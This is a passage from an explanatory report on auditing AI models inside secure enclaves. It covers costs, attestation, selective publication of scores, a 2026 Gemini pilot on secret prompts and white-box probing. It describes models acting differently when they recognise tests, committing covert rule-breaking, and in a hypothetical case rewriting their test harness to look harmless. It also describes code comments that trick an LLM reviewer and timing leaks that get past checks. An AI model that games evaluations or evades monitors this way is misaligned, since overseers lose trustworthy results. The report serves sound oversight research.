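| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
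| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Schnabl and colleagues' table puts the cost of the enclave at $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 for GPU inference. They report a ratio of 21.7, but that compares the GPU with an ordinary processor running without an enclave, which costs $2.61.

Most of that gap comes from running a language model without a GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, a reply of 300 tokens takes nearly three minutes, compared with a second and a half on the GPU. The enclave was only 10 per cent slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of cores. Its price per token was 2.2 times as high, mainly because the team had to rent a machine twice the size and leave half the cores outside the enclave.

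The team expected that GPUs with enclave support would reduce the overhead to about fivefold. Overheads measured since then are much lower. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that enclave mode reduced the output of NVIDIA's H100 by 4 to 8 per cent, and by less with larger workloads. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1 to 3 per cent on the newer B200 with well-configured software and 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in low figures. Their setup also encrypted the traffic between GPUs, so Schnabl and colleagues' remark that enclaves can't span several GPUs is out of date.

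Serving the public this way is harder than testing once. In the pseudocode, the inference enclave answers one prompt and shuts down, and copying the small 4-bit model into an enclave took up to two minutes. Schnabl and colleagues elsewhere speak of a fresh enclave for each user session, which is more practical but would still be demanding for a service with millions of users. (Anthropic and OpenAI have worked on attested serving of their own.)

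A 2026 framework, *Cove*, also makes these audits easier to set up. It provides reusable building blocks, so a new combination of parties and secrets doesn't require a new protocol. Its open-source version runs on Intel's enclave technology, TDX, and its makers demonstrated it on a confidential benchmark.

The prepare protocol lets a developer test the reduced model and deploy the full one, so the test result may not reflect the deployed model's accuracy. On MMLU, the reduced model in the enclave scored 7.5 points below the 16-bit version. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and to a different limit on how much text the model could take in. Leaving out replies that the marking program couldn't parse raises the reduced model's accuracy to 57.4 per cent, so part of the gap comes from formatting. In a separate comparison that counted only valid replies, the 4-bit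 model scored 56.2 per cent and an 8-bit version scored 57.5.

Quantising therefore did little harm to this model's general knowledge. But the prepare attestation proves only that the quantised file came from the original, and an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities can't assume that the two models behave alike. If the evaluator treats models above a certain score as dangerous, the quantised model might score just below that threshold when the original would exceed it. Now that GPU enclaves can hold larger models, the evaluator has good reason to insist on testing the weights that the developer will deploy.

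### Repeating the audit on several platforms

To avoid depending on one manufacturer, Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit separately on several kinds of enclave and letting readers choose which attestation to believe. Someone who distrusts Amazon could look at the result from Intel's or AMD's hardware. The drawback, they note, is that one broken platform is enough to leak the secrets.

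Suppose that an attacker manages to break any given platform with probability p, and that the breaks are independent. A cautious reader accepts a score only if all n platforms attest to it. To fool this reader, the attacker has to break every platform, which happens with probability pⁿ. To steal the weights or the questions, the attacker needs only one. All n platforms hold with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of a leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, this gives:

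| Platforms | Chance that every attestation is forged | Chance that the secrets leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

Running the audit on three platforms instead of one makes a leak almost three times more likely. It also makes forgery 400 times less likely, but only if the reader requires all three results to match. Under that rule, an attacker who breaks one platform can spoil the whole audit by publishing a different score. The risk of forgery is about 0.7 per cent if the reader accepts any two matching results, and remains 5 per cent if the reader trusts a single preferred platform.

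Matching the results is also complicated. The 4-bit model scored 48.6, 51.4 and 52.6 per cent on MMLU in the prototype's three CPU set-ups, differences that Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how the model selects words. A rule for comparing platforms would have to tolerate differences of this size, so a forger could shift the score by two or three points without being detected. Removing the randomness would help, although different chips can still round their sums differently.

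The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *TeeDAO*, assume that each kind of enclave needs its own exploit, and past attacks on Intel's and AMD's designs often relied on different flaws. But *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that one attack, TEE.fail, defeats the protections of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. A 1 per cent chance of an attack that breaks all three platforms would raise the chance of a complete forgery to at least 1 per cent, 80 times the figure in the table.

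The extra secrecy risk is worse for the developer, which can't send only part of a model or recall stolen weights. An evaluator can limit the damage from a leak by sending only some of its questions to the second and third platforms, and it can write new questions, at some expense, to replace any that leak. The developer also gains less from having three signatures, because it usually has a good idea of how its own model performs.

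There is a way around the trade-off for small secrets. The messaging app Signal lets users back up the key to their messages. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Signal splits the key between Intel enclaves at Microsoft, AMD enclaves at Google and Nitro enclaves at Amazon. An attacker has to break all three to recover the key, so the probability of a leak is again pⁿ. However, recovery is less reliable because the user also needs all three to be working.

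Signal's enclaves only store the key and return it, but an enclave that tests a model has to compute with the weights. Methods exist for computing on split secrets, and Xu and colleagues ran some of them across Intel's enclaves and those of the Chinese chip maker Hygon. This took less than 18 per cent longer than the ordinary version of these methods. But the ordinary version is already slow, because the machines have to exchange messages to multiply split numbers, and a model with eight billion weights does roughly eight billion multiplications for every token. For now, each platform that repeats an audit has to hold the complete model in readable form.

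### Runs that nobody publishes

Someone still has to publish a result, however many platforms sign it. In a typical transparency log, the hash of each new state depends on every earlier entry, so outsiders who keep copies will notice if the operator removes or rewrites an entry. But this doesn't help with an audit that someone aborted halfway or a score that was never added to the log.

The best-documented case of selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. The site shows visitors two anonymous answers to their prompt, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. It let companies test unreleased models anonymously and did not publish the scores of those that stayed private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of the site's comparisons and found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the weeks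 before it released Llama 4. Several members of the research team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Selection of this kind inflates a score even if every measurement is honest. A measured score is the model's true strength plus some luck. Write β̂₁, …, β̂_N for the measured scores of N equally good variants. Then for N of two or more,

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k],

which means that the best of several scores is on average higher than any one of them would be. To see how much luck matters in practice, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

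LMArena, which runs the site, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the two identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is only noise. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because choosing the luckier of two noisy scores is what creates the bias. LMArena's better argument is that the bias is small. It calculates a gain of around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as people vote on the released model. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced larger gains, but they report them inconsistently (about 100 points from 10 variants in one place, about 50 from 20 in another), and LMArena objects that the result depends on a spread they chose. The bias is real, but it may be small and temporary on this leaderboard.

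An attested audit has no equivalent of the continued voting that corrects lucky scores on LMArena, so any luck in the signed score stays there after the enclave shuts down. If the prototype's three CPU runs had been real audits, a developer could have published only the highest score, 52.6 per cent, even though the three averaged 50.9. In a test for dangerous capabilities, it would prefer the lowest score, 48.6. Either score could carry a valid attestation. One defence is for the evaluator to retest the chosen model on fresh questions and publish the second score.

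The Cambridge design leaves a faint trace of hidden runs. The audit enclave publishes its first attestation before anyone has loaded anything, so an abandoned audit shows up as an entry without a result. But the entry contains only the software measurement and a public key, so it doesn't show whose model or which test was involved. Whoever controls the network can also cut the connection before the result gets out, and Schnabl and colleagues exclude such denial-of-service attacks from their threat model.

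A more informative log entry at the start of a run would fix much of this. Once both sides had uploaded their files, the enclave would publish the hashes of the model and the test, with the developer's signature, and wait for the log to confirm the entry before running the first test question. An aborted run would then leave a public entry with no result under the developer's name. Without the name, nobody could tell that 27 variants of a model came from one company, because their hashes would be unrelated.

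Logging the start of each audit works better when the test questions are secret. If they are public, a developer can run the test privately and start the official audit only when it likes the score. With secret questions, the developer needs the evaluator for every attempt, though it can still practise on similar questions of its own. The evaluator therefore knows how many runs there have been, and everyone else could learn this from the log even if the evaluator had signed a confidentiality agreement.

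Other fields call this preregistration, and some proposals for AI testing already include a version of it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives full credit only if the report states whether the testers preregistered, publicly or with a credible third party, which results would change their conclusion. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a test's makers published a timestamped plan before building it. Neither is compulsory, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that venues that publish AI research don't require preregistration. An enclave could enforce preregistration by not running the test until the entry is in the log.

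Developers can fairly object that they need to test drafts privately. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, and suggest a limit of perhaps three variants at a time, with every score eventually made public. A public log entry might also alert competitors that a new model is coming. The log could reduce that problem by showing the developer's name and the number of runs immediately, and keeping the hashes sealed until release.

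A blank entry in the log doesn't show why a run stopped. The machine may have crashed, or the developer may have stopped the run because it disliked the early answers. Somebody would need the authority to demand an explanation or a repeat. Under the April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, once a test of an already public model has begun, nobody can pause or stop it, and the site will release the score. For unreleased models, the same rules still let a company test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model partway through.

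## The 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on secret prompts

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an enclave without showing Google their prompts. Google has never released the model's weights, and the evaluators had kept their prompts private, whereas the 2024 trial and the Cambridge prototype had used only public models and questions. The organisers' name for the method, "double-blind evaluation", is open to dispute, because in a double-blind medical trial neither patients nor doctors know who gets the treatment, but everyone in this test knew which model was being tested.

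### The participants and their ties to Google

Google DeepMind was the developer, and the enclave ran in Google's own cloud. OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that collected both sides' files and approvals. Two evaluators ran their tests one after the other.

AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) went first. Its co-founder Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes it as a non-profit think tank that wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". The prompts AVERI used belonged to MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, and came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons keeps a reserve of AILuminate prompts that no model has ever processed, and the pilot drew on this reserve. The prompts dealt with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm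 and violent crime. AVERI encrypted them before the test, then decrypted the model's answers and had its staff grade them. (The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.)

The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a test with its own private prompts, written to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context. The technical report describes the set-up only for AVERI's test and gives almost no detail about this one.

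AILuminate's marking criteria are less secret than its prompts. An MLCommons working group wrote the hazard definitions and the rules for what counts as a violation. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic and Amazon among the group's participants. The prompts came from data providers under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share them widely even within the group. This division makes sense for a safety benchmark, because training a model to meet the published criteria may well make it safer, while training it on the exact prompts mostly improves its score.

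Several participants had ties to Google. Of the technical report's 30 authors, 15 list Google as an affiliation, compared with four from AVERI, two from MLCommons and one from the Singapore institute. Trask lists both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined names Google among the early funders of PySyft. Three weeks before the announcement, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Google and MLCommons had started offering enclaves for testing medical AI on patient data. Google was both the developer and the host in 2026, whereas in 2024 the developer, the host and the maker of the software were three separate organisations. These ties don't suggest bad faith, and earlier cooperation probably made the pilot possible.

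### The machine and the seven steps

The enclave ran on an a3-highgpu-1g, a machine type that Google rents out. The machine has one NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and a processor with Intel TDX, which encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine. The virtual machine ran in Confidential Space, which Google Cloud describes as an environment for computing jointly on sensitive data. Google's own libraries for running Gemini, NVIDIA's software for attesting the GPU, and PySyft ran on top of Confidential Space.

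Google streamed the model's uncompressed weights into the enclave as it started. A Google program called Model Server then ran the model, and other programs in the enclave reached it through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. If all the weights fit in the machine's GPU memory, the model had at most about 80 billion of them at 8 bits each, or 40 billion at 16 bits.

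Trask and colleagues set out a general procedure in seven steps:

1. **Agreement.** The developer gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
2. **Launch.** One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special privilege.
3. **Attestation.** Each party uses PySyft on its own computer to request a signed hash of the enclave's software.
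4. **Mock files.** If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a fake model or a fake benchmark for the other to practise on. They can skip this step when they use a standard interface, as most language models do.
5. **Upload.** Each party sends its real files and its code, with secret passages of the code blacked out.
6. **Review.** Each party reads what it can see of the other's code, together with a certificate about the hidden passages, and approves or refuses.
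7. **Execution.** Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one party or both, as they chose when they submitted the code.

In the 2026 test, the real files arrived before anyone had approved the code. In the 2024 trial, they stayed on each organisation's own servers until both had approved it. Because of this change, PySyft also has to keep the weights and the prompts apart during the review. If the review fails, both sets of secrets are already on a machine that one party launched.

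The technical report does not say which party launched the enclave in the pilot. This matters less than it might seem, because Google could not see the answers and so could not easily have stopped the run if they looked bad. But the host of an enclave can still see how heavily the machine is being used. A model usually writes less when it refuses a dangerous request than when it complies, so the host might be able to infer something about the results from the pace of the run.

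### What the partners published

In Google DeepMind's announcement, Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the "methodology and findings". The report contains no scores, and neither it nor OpenMined's announcement gives the number of prompts, the length of the run or the enclave's measurements. These omissions are defensible in a pilot meant to show that the method works, but they leave readers with no information about how safely Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite behaves and no signed attestation to check. The Cambridge design would have put both the attestation and the score in a public log.

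The report is inconsistent about what left the enclave. Its overview diagram shows aggregate metrics going to the evaluator, but in its description of the experiment, AVERI's staff graded the model's decrypted outputs. The second version is probably accurate, since it is more specific and OpenMined also mentions responses that Google could not see. The difference matters to the developer because full answers could carry far more hidden information out of the enclave than a single score.

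The report's figure for how much an enclave reduces computing performance, less than 5 per cent, comes from a 2023 post by NVIDIA about its own chip. Nobody reports having measured the slowdown in the pilot. The figure is plausible for an H100, on which independent tests found losses of 4 to 8 per cent, but a measurement with Google's own software would have been more informative.

Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main source of delay, but give no timings. The 28 minutes of the 2024 trial were little guide to how long a company's lawyers and security staff would take when real secrets were involved. The 2026 partners could have reported that time, which would probably have been the most useful number for the next evaluator.

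How much Google put at risk depends partly on the model. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview to 17 June 2025, 14 months before the announcement, and Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) presented a successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in March 2026. The announcement mentions only "a Gemini Flash Lite model", without a version number. A thief would still have gained something that Google sells and has never given away, so the secret was real but modest. The partners call the model "frontier-class", which is generous for August 2026.

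Larger models will need a different set-up. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up a terabyte, so storing it takes at least 13 H100s of this kind. The team next plans to spread an evaluation over many machines with encrypted connections between them. It also wants to hide the model's architecture from the evaluator, which was left undone in 2024.

### Approving code that nobody may read

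The developer and the evaluator are each supposed to approve everything that runs, but unlike the two millionaires, they can't both read the whole program. The inference code contains trade secrets, and the evaluator may want to hide how it marks the answers.

Trask and colleagues base their answer on the observation that secret code consists of small functions, which consist of still smaller ones, down to pieces so elementary that they contain no secrets. A modern AI model is mostly a long series of calls to open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, for operations like adding two tables of numbers. These operations are public, and anyone can check that adding two tables does not send a message over the internet. The developer's secret is which operations the model uses, in what order and with what settings.

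A developer can black out sensitive passages of code and use OpenMined's tool, syft-restrict, to confirm that they call only functions on an agreed allowlist. The reasoning is that if no function on the list can send data out of the enclave, or write it somewhere from which it could leave, no combination of them can either.

Suppose that Google's inference code has 1,000 lines, and that 40 of them contain a method for choosing the next word that Google wants to hide. The evaluator reads the other 960 lines and gets a certificate that the hidden ones only multiply, add, sort and compare numbers. The hidden lines may do this in any order, but they can only turn a secret prompt into other numbers and pass these to the next visible line, where the evaluator can follow them. The evaluator can hide its marking code in the same way, and a certificate assures the developer that the hidden lines won't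 send out the weights.

This is an elegant solution, and stronger than a promise. It still leaves several gaps.

The guarantee depends on a correct list, and large software libraries contain functions that do more than their names suggest. For years, for example, PyTorch's function for loading a saved file could run any program hidden in the file unless the user told it not to. Listing one such function by mistake would undo the guarantee for every passage that relies on it.

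The visible code matters as much as the hidden code. If the next visible line writes the hidden passage's output to a file the developer will receive, the hidden passage can hide a prompt in that file using only arithmetic. AVERI's test prevented this particular leak by sending the answers to AVERI.

An allowlist also can't stop code from leaking a prompt through the machine's activity. Hidden code could read the prompt bit by bit and do some extra arithmetic for every 1. The enclave's encryption hides the contents of the memory, but whoever runs the host can see when the machine is busy. At one bit per second, a prompt of 600 characters, compressed to about two bits per character, would take 20 minutes to leak. This only works if the people who wrote the code can also watch the machine, and in this test Google both wrote the code and ran the machine. The method would be elaborate, and nothing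 suggests that Google tried it.

The developer also reveals something about the model's design through the list of functions that a hidden passage of code calls. An expert who sees that the code repeatedly picks the few highest values from a set might guess that the model sends each word to a few specialised sub-networks, a common design for large models.

In the pilot, Google did not apply the method to all of its code, because that would have meant running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite using only components available in open-source libraries. The team judged this too big an engineering job for the project. Some of Google's proprietary code therefore ran without being inspected or checked against the allowlist, and AVERI knew this and accepted it. The technical report doesn't say how much code this was or what it did.

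The difficulty probably arises partly because companies write their own versions of basic operations to get more speed out of their chips. Replacing these with public versions takes engineering time and can make the model slower. If this explanation is right, the same problem will arise with every commercial model and will be largest for the newest and most heavily tuned ones.

The Cambridge design avoids the problem because its open-source image confines the hidden code to a sandbox. A version for AVERI's test could have had a single output channel, encrypted with a key that only AVERI held. AVERI would then have had to trust the sandbox, whose code it could read, but what Google's code did inside would have mattered much less. Google's code could still have leaked information slowly by varying the machine's workload. The technical report says in general terms that an enclave's software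 needs its outgoing messages removed or constrained, but it describes no sandbox or network block around the code that AVERI could not inspect.

### A language model as the code reviewer

Another proposal is to let an AI model read what the two parties can't show each other. The developer and the evaluator would choose an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and load it into an enclave. They would both sign the exact instructions it receives, such as "Does this program send its input anywhere except to the agreed output?" Each would upload its secret code. The model would read all of it, and the enclave would release only a yes or a no, then delete everything.

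An AI reviewer of this kind could judge code as a whole, including proprietary components, so Google would not have to rewrite its software using public ones. It could also check things that an allowlist can't express, such as whether the evaluator's hidden prompts stay within the agreed subject. In the example of the 500 questions about pathogens, the developer would get this assurance without its staff seeing the questions.

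Unlike an allowlist check, which follows fixed rules and gives the same verdict every time, a language model reviewer may miss a well-hidden leak or object to harmless code. False alarms are easier to correct, because the party whose code was rejected knows why it is harmless and has a strong incentive to explain. It could submit a small correction or propose a second question whose answer would clear up the misunderstanding. The enclave would again release only the verdict.

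Missed leaks are more serious because a dishonest party can practise. The reviewer's weights are public, so a developer could run a copy on its own machines and try thousands of disguises until one works, including code comments that trick the model into approving the code. The parties could make this harder by agreeing on several models and having the enclave pick one at random after the upload, so that a disguise has to fool them all. Each side could also add a private filter, which the other can't rehearse against. But a private filter is itself hidden code that reads the other side's secrets, so it needs a sandbox and a strict output limit, perhaps a single bit.

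The reviewer may be most useful for the part that an allowlist doesn't cover. The tool could check everything written in public components, and the reviewer could read the proprietary remainder, which in Google's case nobody outside the company read. Even a fallible reviewer would have told AVERI more than it knew. But neither method helps if the enclave itself is not sound, and in the pilot its soundness depended heavily on Google.

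### The design and the pilot compared

Trask and colleagues describe an ideal version of their method in one part of the technical report and list the pilot's departures from it in another. The list is candid, and without it outsiders would have had little chance of noticing most of these points. Put side by side, the two parts look like this:

| Safeguard | The design | The pilot |
|---|---|---|
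| Inference code | The evaluator reads it, or a tool confirms that hidden passages call only allowlisted functions | Some of Google's code had neither check |
| Operating system in the enclave | Anyone can rebuild it and get the same measurement | The source is open and outsiders have validated the build process, but they cannot reproduce an individual build |
| Checking the attestation | Each party does it for itself | Google's services signed and verified the report |
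| Lowest layers of the hardware | Everyone trusts the manufacturer | The same |
| Switching off the enclave | The party that launched it can do this | The same, though the report doesn't name the party |

Google publishes the operating system's source code and expected measurements. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so anyone who compiles the same source without Google's keys gets a different file and a different hash. Outsiders therefore get a mismatch whether or not there is fraud, which weakens the guarantee. Outside validation of Google's build process partly compensates for this, but a reader still has to trust that Google used the validated process for this build.

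These departures matter for Google DeepMind's public claims. Isaac and colleagues write that Confidential Space makes it possible to "cryptographically verify" that the prompts and the model stay private. But someone has to read the attested software to conclude that it keeps the prompts private, and AVERI could not read all of it.

It was reasonable for AVERI to accept these terms for a first attempt, and its staff helped write the report that discloses the gaps. The report does not specify whether MLCommons, which owned the prompts, or the Singapore institute accepted the same terms before their tests. MLCommons provided only a selection of prompts from its reserve, so a leak would have exposed those prompts and not the whole benchmark.

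### Who would have had to collude

Trask and colleagues claim that a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. A user who finds such collusion unlikely can be very confident that nobody sees the data. This argument assumes that the cloud provider is a third party with no special interest in the data. It makes sense for a hospital that rents a machine from Google and worries about a curious administrator.

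AVERI was hiding its prompts from Google, which was also the host, the publisher of the enclave's operating system, the verifier and the supplier of code that nobody else had read. These roles would have given a dishonest Google at least three ways to get the prompts without help from Intel or NVIDIA.

The simplest way for Google to obtain the prompts would have been to add a line to the uninspected inference code that copied each one to another machine. Every signature would still have been genuine. Google could also have built a version of the operating system with a hidden way to send data out, and published that version's hash as the correct one. Intel's chip would then have produced a valid signature for that hash. And if AVERI relied on Google's verification service, Google could have approved an enclave that was running different software.

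So the collusion claim does not hold for the evaluator's secrets in the pilot as Trask and colleagues describe it. They make the milder admission that using Google's services to sign and verify the attestation "increases the trust placed in it".

Google risked much less, because its weights never left its own cloud. AVERI had no control over the machine, so it could have stolen the weights only by sneaking them past Google through its evaluation code or the model's answers. The pilot therefore doesn't show whether a developer would load a closed model onto a machine that another company runs, which is the decision that enclaves are supposed to make easier.

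The pilot still had an advantage over an API because it reduced the risk of careless leaks, which are common. For example, a company's servers record incoming prompts for debugging, and somebody later collects the records as training data. This spoils the test even though nobody decided to cheat. Trask and colleagues stress this kind of accident. Running the test in an enclave keeps the prompts out of the company's usual records, so somebody generally has to create a leak deliberately. The uninspected code is an exception here too, since software written for a company's own servers may send routine logs back to the company by default.

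Deliberate theft also seems unlikely in this case. Several employees would have had to take part, and the stolen prompts would only have helped a superseded model look good in a test whose scores nobody published. Exposure would have ruined a project that Google was advertising as a step towards trust. A developer would have more reason to steal prompts if the evaluator's findings could delay the release of a new flagship model.

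MLCommons could check for theft afterwards by keeping some reserve prompts that resemble the pilot prompts and testing later Gemini models on both sets. If those models did markedly better on the pilot prompts, this would be evidence that the prompts had entered the training data. The check can't detect a copy that Google only read or stored, and it uses up reserve prompts unless it also runs in an enclave.

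Some of the three weaknesses are harder to fix than others. AVERI, or a service it trusts, could check Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures directly instead of relying on Google's verifier. On its own this would achieve little, because the new verifier would still have to compare the measurements with values that Google supplies. Outsiders also need to be able to reproduce the operating system. Software makers often make this possible by publishing the signatures separately, so that anyone can rebuild the unsigned part and attach them. That would leave the proprietary inference code, which Google would have to rewrite, let someone read, or agree to run in a sandbox.

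### Which weights Google loaded

AVERI also wants to know that it tested the model the public uses, but Trask and colleagues describe no check of this. The layers they list as measured run from the firmware up to the application. The weights arrived separately as the enclave was starting, and the report mentions no step in which anyone hashed them. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop page, attestation can prove that the expected model has been loaded, provided that one trusts the hardware's designer and manufacturer. In the pilot, AVERI apparently had only Google's word that the file was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and that the same file was serving customers.

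Google had little reason to substitute another model when nobody was going to publish a score. In a test with consequences, the developer would have such a reason. An evaluator could make a rough check without new technology by sending the same harmless, non-secret prompts to the model in the enclave and to the public service, then comparing the answers. This would reveal a completely different model, but it might miss a version of the same model trained to be slightly more cautious, because language models vary their answers anyway and a public service may add filters that the enclave lacks.

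### A model that tampers with its own test

Trask and colleagues speculate about testing very advanced models on skills such as hacking. Such a model might attack the test itself by changing its own weights, its sandbox or its harness (the program that gives it tasks and records the results). They suggest that the enclave's hash would then no longer match the attestation and that the machine "would immediately come to a halt".

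This does not follow from their description of measurement. If a model breaks into the harness, the recorded hash stays the same, just as it does when the administrator in their example logs in and edits the software after the enclave has started.

In a hypothetical hacking test that starts at 10:00, the system hashes the harness, and a minute later the evaluator checks the attestation and finds everything in order. At 10:20 the model discovers a flaw in the harness and changes the harness in memory to record every task as failed, which makes the model look harmless. At 10:30 the evaluator asks for another attestation with a new nonce. The signature is valid and the report is fresh, but it contains the hash from 10:00, which still matches.

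Intel TDX has measurement registers that software can update during a run. They record only what software writes to them, and a harness under the model's control is unlikely to record that it has been compromised. A changed hash also would not stop the run by itself. Someone would have to request the new attestation, notice the difference and shut down the machine.

An evaluator could get closer to what Trask and colleagues have in mind by running the harness in a second enclave, with a narrow channel to the one that holds the model. A small monitoring program, also out of the model's reach, could hash the weights again every few minutes and cut the connection if they had changed. The model could still act between checks, so after finding a change the monitor would have to discard any results recorded since the last check that found the weights intact.

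## Letting evaluators look inside the model: the Pour Demain design

If a model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would, its answers will mislead the evaluator, even when the enclave has kept every secret and every signature is genuine. Some evaluators therefore want to examine the model's activations (its intermediate calculations) as well as its answers. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed a way for them to do this inside an enclave without giving them the weights.

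### Why answers may not be enough

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that evaluators need to look inside models. Apollo, which tests models for deception before their release, is most worried about "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. The written reasoning of several recent models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, has contained speculation that the model was being tested.

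Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to measure how thoughts about being tested affect its rate of covert actions, in which the model secretly breaks a rule or withholds information. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. This is good evidence because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change. But they edited text, so the result supports giving evaluators access to the model's reasoning more directly than access to its activations.

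The argument for activations is that a model may recognise a test without writing so. Anthropic looked for signs of this in Claude Mythos Preview and found them in 6.5 per cent of cases, against 0.8 per cent in which the model put the thought into words. One of its methods was the probe, a small program that looks for a particular idea in the activations. In the simplest version, a researcher collects some prompts that look like tests and some that look like real use, and averages the activations for each group at one layer of the model. The difference between the averages is a direction:

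w = μ_test − μ_real

For a new prompt with activations h, the probe's score is w·h. A high score suggests the model is treating the prompt as a test. The researcher can also steer the model as it runs by changing h to h − αw, where α sets how strongly the direction w is suppressed. Anthropic suppressed directions linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

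A probe trained on test-like prompts may respond to their wording rather than to the model's internal representation of being tested, so the 6.5 per cent is an estimate. Steering is a better check, but pushing the activations in any direction can make a model behave oddly. A careful evaluator would also steer with a random vector of the same length and compare the results.

All the results from activations come from Anthropic's staff studying Anthropic's models. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to that of the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo has an interest here, since it does such evaluations for a living, but the request is reasonable because outsiders would otherwise have to take the developer's word for the findings they are supposed to check. Brundage and colleagues describe outside access to internals as "currently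 highly limited". Participants at an event summarised in RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* also thought that evaluation awareness might call for deeper access, but stressed the danger to trade secrets.

### The instrumentation interface

Apollo expects that such tests could take place in "protected and isolated evaluation environments" and leaves the details to others. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, had already started on them. Tlaie now works on the problem at Pour Demain. The current design appears in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. It has three parts: an enclave, an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" that gives the evaluator measurements of the model but no raw weights, and a controlled exit for data. (The paper also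 describes three ways to divide trust over where the system runs.)

The evaluator's program never opens the file of weights. It calls functions that the interface offers. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list four:

- Activation capture copies the model's intermediate numbers.
- Representation steering changes those numbers during a run.
- Expert-routing analysis records which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle each token.
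- Input gradients measure how strongly each part of the prompt affects the output, which could reveal the words that made a model refuse.

Gradients for the weights, rather than the input, would be as large as the model itself. Apollo's minimum also includes training the model further and testing versions with weaker safeguards, which these four functions don't cover.

The evaluator with 500 secret questions may also want to know whether the model recognises them as a test. It uploads the questions, two sets of contrasting prompts and the code for a probe. Inside the enclave, the probe finds a direction in the model's activations that separates the two sets of prompts, and uses it to score all 500 questions. The model then answers the questions twice, once normally and once with that direction suppressed, and the evaluator's code marks both sets of answers. Only the 500 probe scores and 1,000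 marks need to leave the enclave, so the activations, which reveal much more about the model, can stay inside.

Keeping the weights behind an interface gives limited protection, because an evaluator who sees the numbers going into and out of a step in the model may be able to calculate its weights exactly. Many steps multiply a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to give y = Wx. Suppose W is a two-by-two table. If the input (1, 0) gives (2, 0) and the input (0, 1) gives (1, 3), these outputs are the two columns of W, so they reveal all four weights. For a 6,000-by-6,000 table, an evaluator needs to capture the activations on both sides for 6,000 independent inputs, which a long document could supply. It can then calculate all 36 million weights without requesting any of them. At two bytes each, they take up only 72 megabytes (MB), so the developer also needs to limit what the evaluator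 can take out.

### The trial on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain tried part of this design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights made by the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and read its activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute. Tinfoil, a company that rents out enclaves, hosted the trial, and McCann-Sayles and Verma published their account on Tinfoil's site.

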